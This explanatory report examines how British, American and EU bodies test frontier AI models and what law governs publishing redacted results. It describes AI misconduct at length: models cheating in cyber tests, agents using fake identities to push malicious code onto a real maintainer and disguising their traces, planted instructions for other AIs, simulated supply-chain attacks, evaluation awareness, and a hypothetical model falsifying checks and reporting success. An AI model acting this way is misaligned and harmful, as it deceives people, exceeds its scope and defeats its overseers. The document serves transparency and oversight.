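# Government publication of redacted AI model evaluation results: legal authority and transparency

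## Who tests AI models for governments, and what a redacted result is

Public bodies in the United Kingdom and the United States test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the European Commission has the legal power to do so. Some tests take place before a model is released. The tests cover what a model can do, such as break into a computer network, and how it tends to behave, including whether it misleads people or breaks the rules of its task. Officials must then decide how much of the results to publish. Their choice is usually limited, because the developer may have supplied the model in confidence and a detailed result may help an attacker.

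Redaction means removing specified parts of a document so that the publisher can release the rest. How useful a redacted result is to a reader depends on what information the evaluator had originally, which is usually much more than a score.

### What an evaluation produces

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Britain's testing body, then called the AI Safety Institute (2024), listed several techniques. Its staff run automated tests that put sets of questions to a model. Experts "red-team" the model, probing it and trying to break its safeguards. Other studies measure whether a model helps a person do something harmful more than a web search would. Agent evaluations test systems that plan and act over many steps, using tools such as a web browser.

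Scores are the most familiar test results. On 1 December 2026 the institute reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built to be hard to attack. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, reached the target in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

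Each score is based on a transcript, or trajectory, which is the full sequence of the model's reasoning and actions in one run. A score is hard to trust without the transcript, because the model may have found the answer online instead of working it out. The AI Security Institute's July 2026 post *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that staff read transcripts by hand for all the capability results they publish. For its study of cheating, the institute also used a second language model to flag suspicious actions. The second model misses some cases, so the institute treats the resulting counts as lower bounds.

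A result also includes the evaluator's judgement of what the numbers mean. In the Zero Energy test, the evaluators had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, cautioned that the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. If an editor removed these caveats and left the scores, the report would mislead readers even though the remaining figures were accurate.

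Evaluators also advise the developer. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes using test findings to strengthen safeguards in partnership with AI companies. This advice is often the least suitable material for publication, because a precise description of a weakness in a safeguard could also help an attacker exploit it.

These tests do not certify that a model is safe. In 2024 the AI Security Institute said it gave no warranty that its feedback was accurate. In later guidance on third-party testing, it judged the science too young to give confident assurance that a system is safe, and described an independent evaluation as a snapshot of a system at one point in time.

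### The three bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Ministers launched it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it took its present name in February 2025. It tests models under voluntary access agreements, which developers have no legal obligation to make. AISI is not a regulator and cannot block a release. A House of Commons committee wants a separate regulator with that power. *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, a November 2026 news report from the Society for Computers & Law, lists the lack of any statutory power to access models among the gaps the committee identified. Developers may also withhold consent for reasons outside Britain. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed a *Politico* report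 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this when the article appeared.

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. By late October 2026 the press was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). CAISI also tests by agreement. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree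 to let US government test AI models*, OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their existing agreements, so every major American frontier developer was then taking part. CAISI cannot block a release, although other officials sometimes can. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, while CAISI's own evaluations seem to have had little influence on the outcome.

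Unlike the other two, the AI Office has legal powers to evaluate models. It is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the European Union's main statute on artificial intelligence. According to the Commission's *Article 92* page, the office may evaluate a model to check a provider's compliance when the information already gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at Union level. The Commission may request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and a provider that refuses faces fines. The Act does not require a licence before a general-purpose model is released, but under Article 93 the Commission may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

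### Deceptive behaviour, cheating and evaluation awareness

Deceptive behaviour is model conduct that misleads people or hides what the model did. The term does not assume human-like intent. In Britain, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed "deceiving human operators" among the abilities and tendencies that might lead to loss of control. A clear case came in July 2026, during a cyber test in which the AI Security Institute (AISI) had given its agents open internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent created several fake online identities and used them to press the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

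Cheating overlaps with deception but is distinct from it. AISI defines cheating as an action outside the scope of the task, or against its explicit rules, that reaches the goal by a shortcut the task was not meant to permit. The label does not necessarily imply deceptive intent. For example, a model that looks up the answer on the internet, against the rules, and openly says so has cheated without deceiving anyone. A model can also deceive its user without breaking any rule of the test, by failing honestly and then reporting success. The difference matters when drafting a public report because a second reader can check an allegation of cheating against the rules and the transcript. An allegation of deception also needs evidence of concealment or of a false impression, which a developer probably has more room to dispute.

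A model's own account is not enough to establish whether it was deceptive. Every model in AISI's analysis tried to cheat some of the time, and when evaluators asked about it afterwards, the models described the conduct as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. Evaluators looking for deception therefore rely heavily on records of what the model did, which are long, technical and awkward to publish.

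Test results are harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. The model might behave better than it would in use, and the finding would then understate the problem. It might also treat real people as characters in an exercise, which would make the finding a poor guide to its behaviour outside tests. After the July incident, AISI could not say with certainty when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed the scenario was fictional. Leaving this uncertainty out of a published finding overstates what the evaluators know.

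Publication can also cause test contamination, in which a test loses its value because its questions or methods have reached a model's training data or its developer. AISI raised a related concern in 2024, when it said it kept the details of its methods confidential because disclosure could allow manipulation.

### Forms of publication

Full publication in the strict sense would include all scores, transcripts, methods and advice. AISI does not promise this. Its 2024 policy was to publish a "select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national security-related information. The Zero Energy report comes fairly close to full publication, with named models, success rates, costs and a long list of caveats.

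Publishing a redacted document means removing the parts of the complete document that must stay private. These may include confidential commercial information (business information, such as trade secrets, that the law protects from disclosure) and classified information (information that a government has formally restricted because its release could damage national security). European officials call a copy without business secrets and other protected information a "non-confidential version".

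Readers of a redacted document can usually see where material was removed and ask what it was. They can't see what officials left out when writing a report, though the omissions may be just as large. AISI's "select portion" policy allows such omissions, so the absence of black bars on a government report is weak evidence that the report is complete.

Evaluators can also publish findings without naming the developers, by anonymising or aggregating the results. The AI Safety Institute's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024) anonymised its subjects, identifying them only as five large language models already in public use. Aggregated publication merges many results into a trend. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on two years of testing and found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. Developers have less reason to object to either form,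 and the public learns something about the state of the technology. However, the public cannot learn whose model did what, which is what a customer or legislator would most want to know about deceptive behaviour.

Results shared confidentially are not published, but may go to the developer, another agency or a party affected by the test. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across the American government, to give feedback on national security questions, and CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments. AISI told GitHub, the code-hosting platform involved in the July incident, about the agents' activity before publishing its own account. Some confidential findings later appear in a system card, the developer's report on a model's capabilities, tests and risks, published at or near release. The developer controls how those findings are worded. Transformer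 found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none.

### Four legal questions

Whether a public body may publish a finding, and whether it must, depends on four questions:

1. How did the body get the information?
2. Is it empowered to publish?
3. Does any rule forbid publication?
4. Does any rule oblige it to publish?

A body that tests AI models for a government can get information by consent, by compulsion, or by using a product that anyone can buy. Consent generally comes with conditions, which outsiders may not know. In September 2026, CBS News reported that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

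Public bodies that test AI models generally need a legal basis to publish results, such as a specific statute or the general powers of their department, whereas a private researcher may publish anything the law does not forbid. Contracts, secrecy statutes, and the law protecting confidences and trade secrets can prohibit publication. These prohibitions usually cover particular pieces of information rather than a whole document, which is why redaction can work. A body that has the power to publish and faces no prohibition may still choose not to, unless it has a legal duty to publish. In June 2026, the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.

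A hypothetical finding shows how the answers differ. Suppose an evaluator asks an unreleased model to make fifty software repairs. In six of them, the model rewrites the checking program so that a broken repair passes, then tells the user that the repair works. The evaluator now has the count of these cases, fifty transcripts, a note that the possibility of a test came up twice in the model's reasoning, and advice to the developer about a weakness in its monitoring tool.

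Suppose the developer supplied the model under a voluntary access agreement that bars the evaluator from naming the model before launch or describing the monitoring tool. The evaluator's department has the power to publish research, but no rule requires it to. It may lawfully report that an unnamed frontier model falsified its checks in six out of fifty runs, wait until launch and name the model, or publish nothing.

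If the evaluator instead runs the same fifty repairs after launch, through the paid service open to any customer, the count is the same but publishing it is legally easier. The agreement's ban on naming the model has expired, though the service's ordinary terms of use still apply. The advice about the monitoring tool may still have to stay private if it relies on what the developer's engineers explained in confidence. Either way, the evaluator has no duty to publish.

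If a regulator can obtain a model by statutory order, the developer cannot block the test by refusing consent. But publication may become harder, because laws that compel a company to hand over its secrets commonly require officials to protect them. The AI Act, for example, gives regulators the power to test models and also imposes a duty of confidentiality. A legislature could also require the regulator to publish a summary, even if the full transcripts had to remain secret.

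Finally, suppose one of the six transcripts contains a working attack on widely used server software. The evaluator might have to withhold that transcript on security grounds even if the developer agreed to its publication, but it could still publish the count of six in fifty the same day.

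## What a government report on deceptive behaviour contains

Between July and September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published three accounts of models cheating, deceiving people or attacking systems outside their task. In July it measured how often models broke the rules of its cyber tests. In August it reported on an evaluation in which agents acted against real people on the live internet. In September it reported on whether a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, would do similar things in a simulation. All three name commercial models and give figures, so they are a good guide to how much a government evaluator can disclose and what it tends to leave out.

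### Cheating in cyber tests

The July study used the AI Security Institute's ordinary cyber tests, in which a model must find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer system. Finding it requires hacking, such as taking a program apart to see how it works or exploiting a flaw in it. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. The institute set a scope and rules for each task, and counted a shortcut that breached either as cheating.

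The study names five models: Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI charted the percentage of runs in which each model tried to cheat, whether or not it succeeded, and all five did in some runs. To the best of its knowledge, AISI had not published any success achieved by cheating as a genuine capability. More capable models did not cheat more often, which AISI took to mean that how a developer trains a model matters as well as the model's raw ability. Common methods were searching the internet for solutions, attacking a machine that was not the target, and probing the test software for the answer.

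AISI used a second language model, the monitor, to find the attempts. It labelled both whole runs and individual actions. Staff revised it several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how much it missed. AISI calls its counts lower bounds, but the text of the study does not give the share missed. If the monitor caught four in five cheating runs, for example, a reported rate of 10% would suggest a true rate of 12.5%. Calling the counts lower bounds assumes that false alarms are rare, since each one raises the count.

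When AISI asked the models about their conduct, the models did not consistently mention the cheating. When a model did acknowledge an action, it often described the action as allowed, which AISI thought might reflect a genuine misunderstanding.

The study's most striking case came from a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible. The model kept trying, and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI named models elsewhere in the study but not here, so readers cannot tell which developer's customers should be most concerned.

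### The August incident report

AISI published the cheating study on 21 July. Four days later, agents in another of its cyber tests began acting against outsiders.

This evaluation compared an existing simulated network with a new one. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on the two networks in a total of 122 runs. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous activity. In 10 of the runs, an agent went beyond the limits of the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

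Most of the 19 were part of one long effort by the Mythos 5 agent that used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept malicious code. In the same effort, it sent messages and files to real people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code. There were also attempts to plant hidden instructions where other AI systems might pick them up. One agent posted public offers to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it left behind.

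AISI accepted that its own choices had contributed to the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. Nobody had told the agents to avoid manipulating people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. But faulty prompts only partly explain the behaviour, since it also occurred in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

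The report came out on 4 August, a week after AISI's security staff noticed the activity. A private testing firm disclosed similar incidents the same day (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

AISI promised tighter controls on internet access, monitoring that can flag or block actions during a test, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. On 1 October it published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, which it describes as an update on its recent security changes and the work that remains. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI also ran its Zero Energy test, which it reported on in December, with the internet off. This makes results from before and after the incident hard to compare. An agent with no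 internet connection cannot contact a real maintainer, so a clean record in a closed test is weak evidence that the model would leave outsiders alone.

### The simulated test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release in a simulation, which let evaluators watch for attacks on outsiders without putting any at risk. It published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* on 28 September 2026. A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through software the victim relies on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra carried out a complete attack of this kind in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts disputing accurate security reviews.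 AISI had again switched off the model's cyber classifiers.

Evaluators then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks against targets on the simulated internet.

Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This affects how to interpret the 29.2%, because a model that asks, gets a vague answer and goes ahead has a different fault from one that never asks, and developers would probably correct the two faults differently.

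OpenAI's own tests were more favourable to Astra. Its system card described Astra as stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, based partly on a simulation using tasks drawn from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra received 34 of the more serious flags across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra's rate was about one such flag in every 1,600 tasks, whereas AISI recorded an attack in more than one run in four.

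Both results can be right, because OpenAI drew on a broad range of its own coding work, while AISI used information from earlier incidents to look for one kind of failure. OpenAI's figure is more useful for choosing a coding assistant for routine work and AISI's for deciding how closely to supervise an agent on a hard security task, so either figure alone would mislead someone making the other decision.

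### The August report, field by field

An editor deciding what to publish can divide a finding like the August one into nine fields. The table below covers AISI's public post. AISI also released a longer technical report, which includes some of the details the post omits.

| Field | Status in the post | What AISI published | What the post left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name and version | In part | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | The other five models |
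| Conditions | In part | Open internet, classifiers off, some faulty prompts | How many runs had faulty prompts |
| Number of runs | In part | 122 in all, 43 with Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol | How the other 44 divided between models |
| Rate | In part | 10 runs in 122 | Separate rates for each model |
| Severity | In part | The four most significant behaviours; no real-world harm found | Details of actions that had a limited real-world effect |
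| Excerpts | Not published | None; the technical report has short extracts | Transcripts |
| Method | In part | Automated scanning of transcripts, with expert review | How often the scan makes mistakes |
| Affected parties | In part | GitHub | The people and the project targeted |
| Developer's response | Not published | Only that AISI was working with both companies | The companies' own accounts |

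AISI named the two models that misbehaved, which is what those models' customers most need to know. It did not name the other five, which took no unsanctioned actions in their 44 runs. Those five may stay within limits more reliably, or they may have been too weak to get as far as the two named models. Readers cannot judge which without knowing what the five were.

A report that omits which safeguards were active would badly mislead readers. If AISI had written only that Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real project, customers might reasonably have expected the same from the product they use. AISI explained that the models were not commercially available in the configuration it tested, and that it had no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. But the missing classifiers do not fully explain the behaviour, because a classifier blocks some of what a model tries to do,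 and the August runs are evidence of what these models tried. AISI also warned of harm from agents working inside a developer's research systems or for people with privileged access, where the usual filters may not apply.

Stating the test conditions also lets outsiders disagree about what a result means. The day after publication, Simon Willison, a software developer, wrote on his blog that the attacks were "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had combined internet access with disabled classifiers. He could make that argument because AISI had published both facts.

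AISI's post was also unclear about what the agents had been told they could do. According to *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026), the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but it did not say how they could and could not use the open internet. An agent that contacts a stranger under such a prompt has gone beyond what the evaluators intended, which is a weaker charge than breaking a written rule. If a report calls the behaviour "unsanctioned" without giving the prompt's terms, readers cannot tell which of the two happened.

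Readers can use the run counts to calculate rates that the post does not give. The 19 actions occurred in ten of the 122 runs, or about 8%. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions both came from one of its 35 runs, or about 3%. The other nine runs must therefore be among Mythos 5's 43, or 21%, so the overall rate of 8% describes neither model well. Dividing the 19 actions by the 122 runs would be worse, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. Even comparing 21% with 3% may be unfair to Mythos 5, since the post does not explain how the faulty prompts were spread between the models.

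A rate without its denominator also hides how uncertain it is. Help Net Security reported Astra's 29.2% without the number of runs, so it could mean seven attacks in 24 runs or 140 in 480. A standard 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates that fit the result) would run from 15% to 49% with 24 runs, and from 25% to 33% with 480. The smaller test would support the claim that Astra sometimes does this, but would be a poor basis for estimating how often.

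AISI's handling of the Zero Energy results shows that a report can explain its denominator briefly. Mathur reported that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. A reader who distrusts the exclusion can count that run as a failure and get a success rate of 92%.

Dropping one word can also change the scope of a finding. The July study opens with the claim that AISI found cheating in "all of our capability evaluations", but AISI's index of posts summarises the study as covering "all of our cyber capability evaluations". The narrower wording is correct because the study analysed only cyber tests.

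To judge severity, readers need to know what happened and how close it came to being worse. AISI reported that the most serious attempts failed, but that several failed only narrowly, because people were alert and not because of a technical barrier. A report that mentioned only the failure would be accurate but would make the defences sound stronger than they were. Describing the attack without the refusal would suggest that malicious code had reached the public.

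The technical report has the clearest redactions. In its diagram of the worst case, the AI Security Institute (AISI) replaced the names of people and accounts with labels and summarised the agent's reasoning, marking the summaries as such. Readers can still follow who replied to whom without knowing the maintainer's name, and publishing it would have drawn attention to someone the agent had already targeted. Summarising the reasoning is a greater loss to readers, because the original wording is some of the best evidence of what the agent was trying to do. Outside review can partly make up for this. AISI said it intended to work with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, on a third-party review of the incident, though the two had not yet settled its scope.

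AISI told OpenAI about the incident on 3 August, the day before both organisations published. OpenAI's account describes what GPT-5.6 Sol did in more detail than AISI's post. In one case the model reused an access credential that another developer's agent had left in public, and registered accounts with outside services. In the other it made a server in the test environment reachable from the internet, although the setup did not work. OpenAI also reported AISI's view that the task required neither action. But OpenAI referred to Anthropic only as "another lab", so someone who read only OpenAI's account would not learn whose models had taken the other 17 actions. Anthropic later said that it planned its own alignment assessment of the transcripts, a study of why the model acted as it did.

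### Inferring intent

Evaluators can establish what a model did more easily than whether it meant to deceive anyone, because a false statement alone could be a mistake. They therefore look for signs that the model was trying to shape what people believed, such as concealment, invented identities or a plan to disguise something.

The August incident produced unusually good evidence of this kind. According to AISI's summary of its reasoning, the agent planned to have a second fake account post a few minutes after its own reply, so that the comment would look independent. This plan is difficult to read as an error, but it does not show whether the agent thought the maintainer was real. The agent also seems to have attacked the project because it mistakenly believed the project was connected to its task.

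The AI Security Institute (AISI) refers to "potentially deceptive behaviours" in one passage and states in another that "deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task". Both wordings are defensible. The agent tried to create false beliefs, which is enough to describe its conduct as deceptive, but AISI hedged because it could not be sure what the agent understood. An editor who kept only one of these passages would change how serious the finding sounded.

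Written reasoning is also an uneven source of evidence. In the July study, the AI Security Institute had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of reasoning because it did not have full access to their reasoning. Opus 4.7 rarely wrote down any reasoning for the action that counted as cheating. Other models' reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating before they took it, which is strong evidence that they had at least registered the rule. The evidence of intent that an evaluator can publish therefore depends partly on the access a developer grants, and a model may look more innocent if its reasoning is hidden.

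AISI named awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its September test, and claimed only that the model might attempt the same conduct outside a simulation. Newer models may make this limitation worse. Transformer reported that, according to OpenAI, Astra can manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information and is remarkably aware of being evaluated.

On 23 October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a post on why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack. The basic facts had been public since early August. An evaluator can publish what a model did before settling its motives, provided that the report keeps the two apart. For the August case, a careful author could write that the agent used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer, that it mentioned making the comment look independent in its reasoning, and that AISI did not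 know whether the agent believed the maintainer was real. A developer would find those statements harder to dispute than the claim that its model had lied.

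## The United Kingdom: publication under voluntary agreements

AISI published its findings on Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra although no Act of Parliament gives it the power to do so. It relies on the ordinary powers of its parent department, DSIT. Its founding document is a DSIT policy paper that turned the temporary Frontier AI Taskforce into a permanent institute, which would "appropriately share its findings" with regulators, companies and the public. AISI's arrangements with developers limit publication more tightly, because developers can sue if it discloses confidential information or simply stop sending it models.

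### A department's power to publish

AISI is a team inside government with no legal existence apart from the Crown, the legal person through which central government acts. Ministers set its remit. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that he had "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from. He also ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech. He needed no vote in Parliament for any of this, and the same authority would presumably let a minister withhold a report or order its release.

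The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*, published on 22 July 2026, announced that responsibility for AISI would move to the Cabinet Office and that other departments would take over DSIT's functions. In late November, AISI's website still described it as part of DSIT. The move probably makes no difference to AISI's power to publish, because both departments act for the Crown. Any agreement a developer signed with DSIT would need a successor department, and ministers can transfer rights and liabilities by an order under the Ministers of the Crown Act 1975.

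Courts have held that the Crown, as a legal person, can do what an ordinary person can do unless a law forbids it. In *R v Secretary of State for Health, ex parte C* (2000), the Court of Appeal upheld the health department's list of people it considered unsuitable to work with children. No statute authorised the list, and an employer who consulted it might refuse someone a job. Publishing a test report on a company's product seems modest by comparison.

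The Supreme Court has been less sure of the reasoning. In *R (New College London) v Home Secretary* (2013), Lord Sumption accepted that government can carry on its ordinary business without statutory authority, but doubted whether the comparison with a private person suits governmental acts, as opposed to making contracts or hiring staff. A developer might argue that an official finding of deception is governmental because it carries more weight than a private person's. The argument would probably fail, because telling the public about state-funded research is a fairly ordinary part of governing. No court appears to have ruled on an AISI report.

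Public law limits how AISI uses this power. A court can overturn a decision to publish if it is irrational, if officials ignored something the law required them to consider, or if they broke a clear promise without good reason. Fairness may also require AISI to let a developer respond to serious criticism before publishing it. OpenAI had a day's notice of the August report. That short notice is easier to defend for an urgent incident than for a contested judgement about what a model was trying to do. Statutes also override the general power. Data protection law applies to information about the people the agents targeted, and the Official Secrets Act 1989 restricts disclosure of some security information.

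A developer could also sue for libel. Under the Defamation Act 2013, a company must show that the statement caused or was likely to cause it serious financial loss, and AISI would have a complete defence if the statement was substantially true. That defence is easier to establish for a report that describes what a model did than for one that says the model lied.

### What is known about the agreements

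AISI's access to models began with political promises. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. DSIT's founding paper recorded a pledge of "priority access" from the leading companies. It said the government would seek the same for the new institute, including the ability to share results "as appropriate", but did not say who would decide what was appropriate.

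Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that a committee of MPs found in 2024 that, despite the pledge, the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release. The committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused.

In February 2025 the government announced a more formal arrangement, a new agreement with Anthropic. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* described the agreement as being about "AI opportunities" and economic growth. Whittaker's note for the law firm Burges Salmon, *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, recorded that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported voluntary collaborations with AISI in October 2025. It also mentioned an earlier AISI update on the "deep system access" that developers provide.

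The terms on which AISI receives models do not appear to be public. Official accounts do not say whether a developer may read a report in advance, mark parts of it as confidential or veto it. Advance reading can improve a report by catching factual mistakes, and a right to mark trade secrets would leave AISI free to publish the rest. A veto, however, would let the developer decide what the public learns about its own model.

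A contract could also restrict AISI more than the general law does. If AISI had promised not to name a model without consent, naming it would be a breach even if the name were already public. The department might argue that a government cannot use a contract to give up its freedom to act for the public good, a principle the court applied in *Amphitrite v The King* (1921). Later judges have read that case narrowly, and a department that depends on companies' goodwill has little reason to test the argument in court.

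Governments often record voluntary agreements in a memorandum of understanding, which the parties usually do not intend to be legally binding. A memorandum could still serve as evidence in court that both sides understood certain information to be secret.

### Breach of confidence

English law protects confidential information even where no contract exists. The usual starting point is *Coco v A.N. Clark (Engineers)* (1969). Marco Coco had designed a moped engine and discussed it with a manufacturer, which then broke off talks and built an engine of its own. Mr Justice Megarry set out what a claimant must prove:

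1. The information has "the necessary quality of confidence".
2. The recipient obtained it in circumstances importing an obligation of confidence.
3. The recipient used it without authority, to the detriment of the person who supplied it.

Coco failed to get an injunction because he had not shown clearly enough what was secret or that the company had misused it. A developer suing AISI would face the same burden. It would have to identify the information it wanted to protect, and could not just claim that the whole evaluation was confidential.

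The earlier example shows how the test works. A model falsified its checks in six of fifty software repairs and told its user that the repairs worked. AISI wants to publish the count, the model's name and some transcripts.

The first element excludes information that is already public or trivial. An unreleased model's name would normally qualify as confidential until launch, and a description of the developer's monitoring tool might qualify for years. The six falsified checks are harder to classify because AISI wrote and ran the tasks and counted the failures, and the developer may not have known about them until AISI told it.

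*Douglas v Hello!* (2007) suggests that AISI does not own everything it observes. Two film stars had sold one magazine the exclusive right to photographs of their wedding and banned guests from taking pictures. A photographer got in, and a rival magazine published his photographs. The House of Lords held the rival liable to the first magazine, even though the photographer had made the pictures himself. The couple had controlled access and made the conditions clear. A developer that lets AISI into a private system on similar conditions could argue that those conditions cover what the testers see there.

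Its argument would be weaker for a model on sale to the public. In *Mars v Teknowledge* (1999), a company had taken apart a coin-sorting machine and decrypted the program inside. The judge held that the information was not confidential, because anyone could buy the machine and a skilled buyer could work out how it operated. An online model is somewhat different because customers never hold the program and agree to terms of use, but it would still be hard to argue that the way it answers an ordinary paying customer is secret.

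The second element is whether a reasonable person in AISI's position would have realised that the developer was supplying the information in confidence. For an unreleased model, they almost certainly would have. Public bodies have particular reason for care because they generally may not use confidential information received for their official work for any other purpose. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *R (Ingenious Media) v HMRC* (2016), holding that tax officials had acted unlawfully by telling journalists, off the record, about a businessman's involvement in tax avoidance schemes. The court also decided the question of confidence for itself, without deferring to the officials' view of what was reasonable.

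The main dispute is therefore likely to be over whether the AI Safety Institute (AISI) had authority to publish. A developer that supplied a model after February 2024, when AISI announced its "select portion" policy, knew it was dealing with a body that publishes. AISI could argue that the developer had accepted some publication unless their agreement said otherwise. This argument is much stronger for the count of six in fifty than for the monitoring tool, which is the sort of proprietary detail that AISI said it would restrict. Megarry left open whether a claimant must always prove detriment, but a developer that lost customers over the report could easily show it.

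The table gives the likely position for each part of the finding if the agreement does not deal with publication.

| Part of the finding | Source | Before launch | After public launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's name | Developer | Confidential | Public |
| Test tasks and rules | AISI | AISI may publish | AISI may publish |
| Count of six in fifty | AISI's observation | Publishable if it does not identify the model | Probably publishable with the name |
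| Transcripts | The developer's model doing AISI's tasks | Probably confidential | Depends on how AISI got access |
| Reasoning that customers cannot see | Developer, through special access | Confidential | Probably still confidential |
| How the monitoring tool works | Developer | Confidential | Probably still confidential |

If AISI finds that a model was deceptive, it might therefore be allowed to publish what the model did but required to withhold the reasoning that best explains it.

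A developer that learned of a report in advance might ask a court to stop its publication. Under the Crown Proceedings Act 1947, a court hearing an ordinary civil claim cannot grant an injunction against the Crown, but it can declare the parties' rights. A government would be expected to respect such a declaration. A court can grant an injunction against a minister in judicial review, the procedure for challenging public decisions.

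### The public interest defence

AISI could lawfully break a confidence if the public interest in disclosure outweighed the public interest in confidentiality. The closest precedent is *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984). Lion made a breath-testing machine that the police used to convict drunk drivers. Two former employees gave a newspaper internal documents that cast doubt on the machine's accuracy. Although Lion had done nothing criminal, the Court of Appeal allowed publication because people might be convicted on bad evidence.

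A model that falsifies software checks raises a similar concern once customers depend on it. The public interest in disclosing the model's name, the count and the test conditions would be strongest, because customers need these to protect themselves. It would rarely justify describing the monitoring tool, because customers do not need the description and an attacker could use it. A court would consider each disclosure separately, so one serious finding would not justify publishing everything AISI knew.

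The defence is weaker before launch, because there are no customers to warn and AISI can tell the developer privately. The case for publication would be stronger if the developer ignored the warning and prepared to release the model, or was already using it widely inside the company.

A court would also give weight to the fact that AISI promised confidentiality freely. In *Prince of Wales v Associated Newspapers* (2006), the Court of Appeal asked whether the public interest justified breaching the duty of confidence, which is a harder test to meet than whether the information was of public interest. AISI would have to explain why it had agreed to secrecy and then changed its mind. The developer would add that breaking the agreement would discourage other companies from sharing their models, leaving the public less well protected. This argument is serious, but it is strongest for the companies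 whose cooperation the government most needs.

### Named and unnamed results

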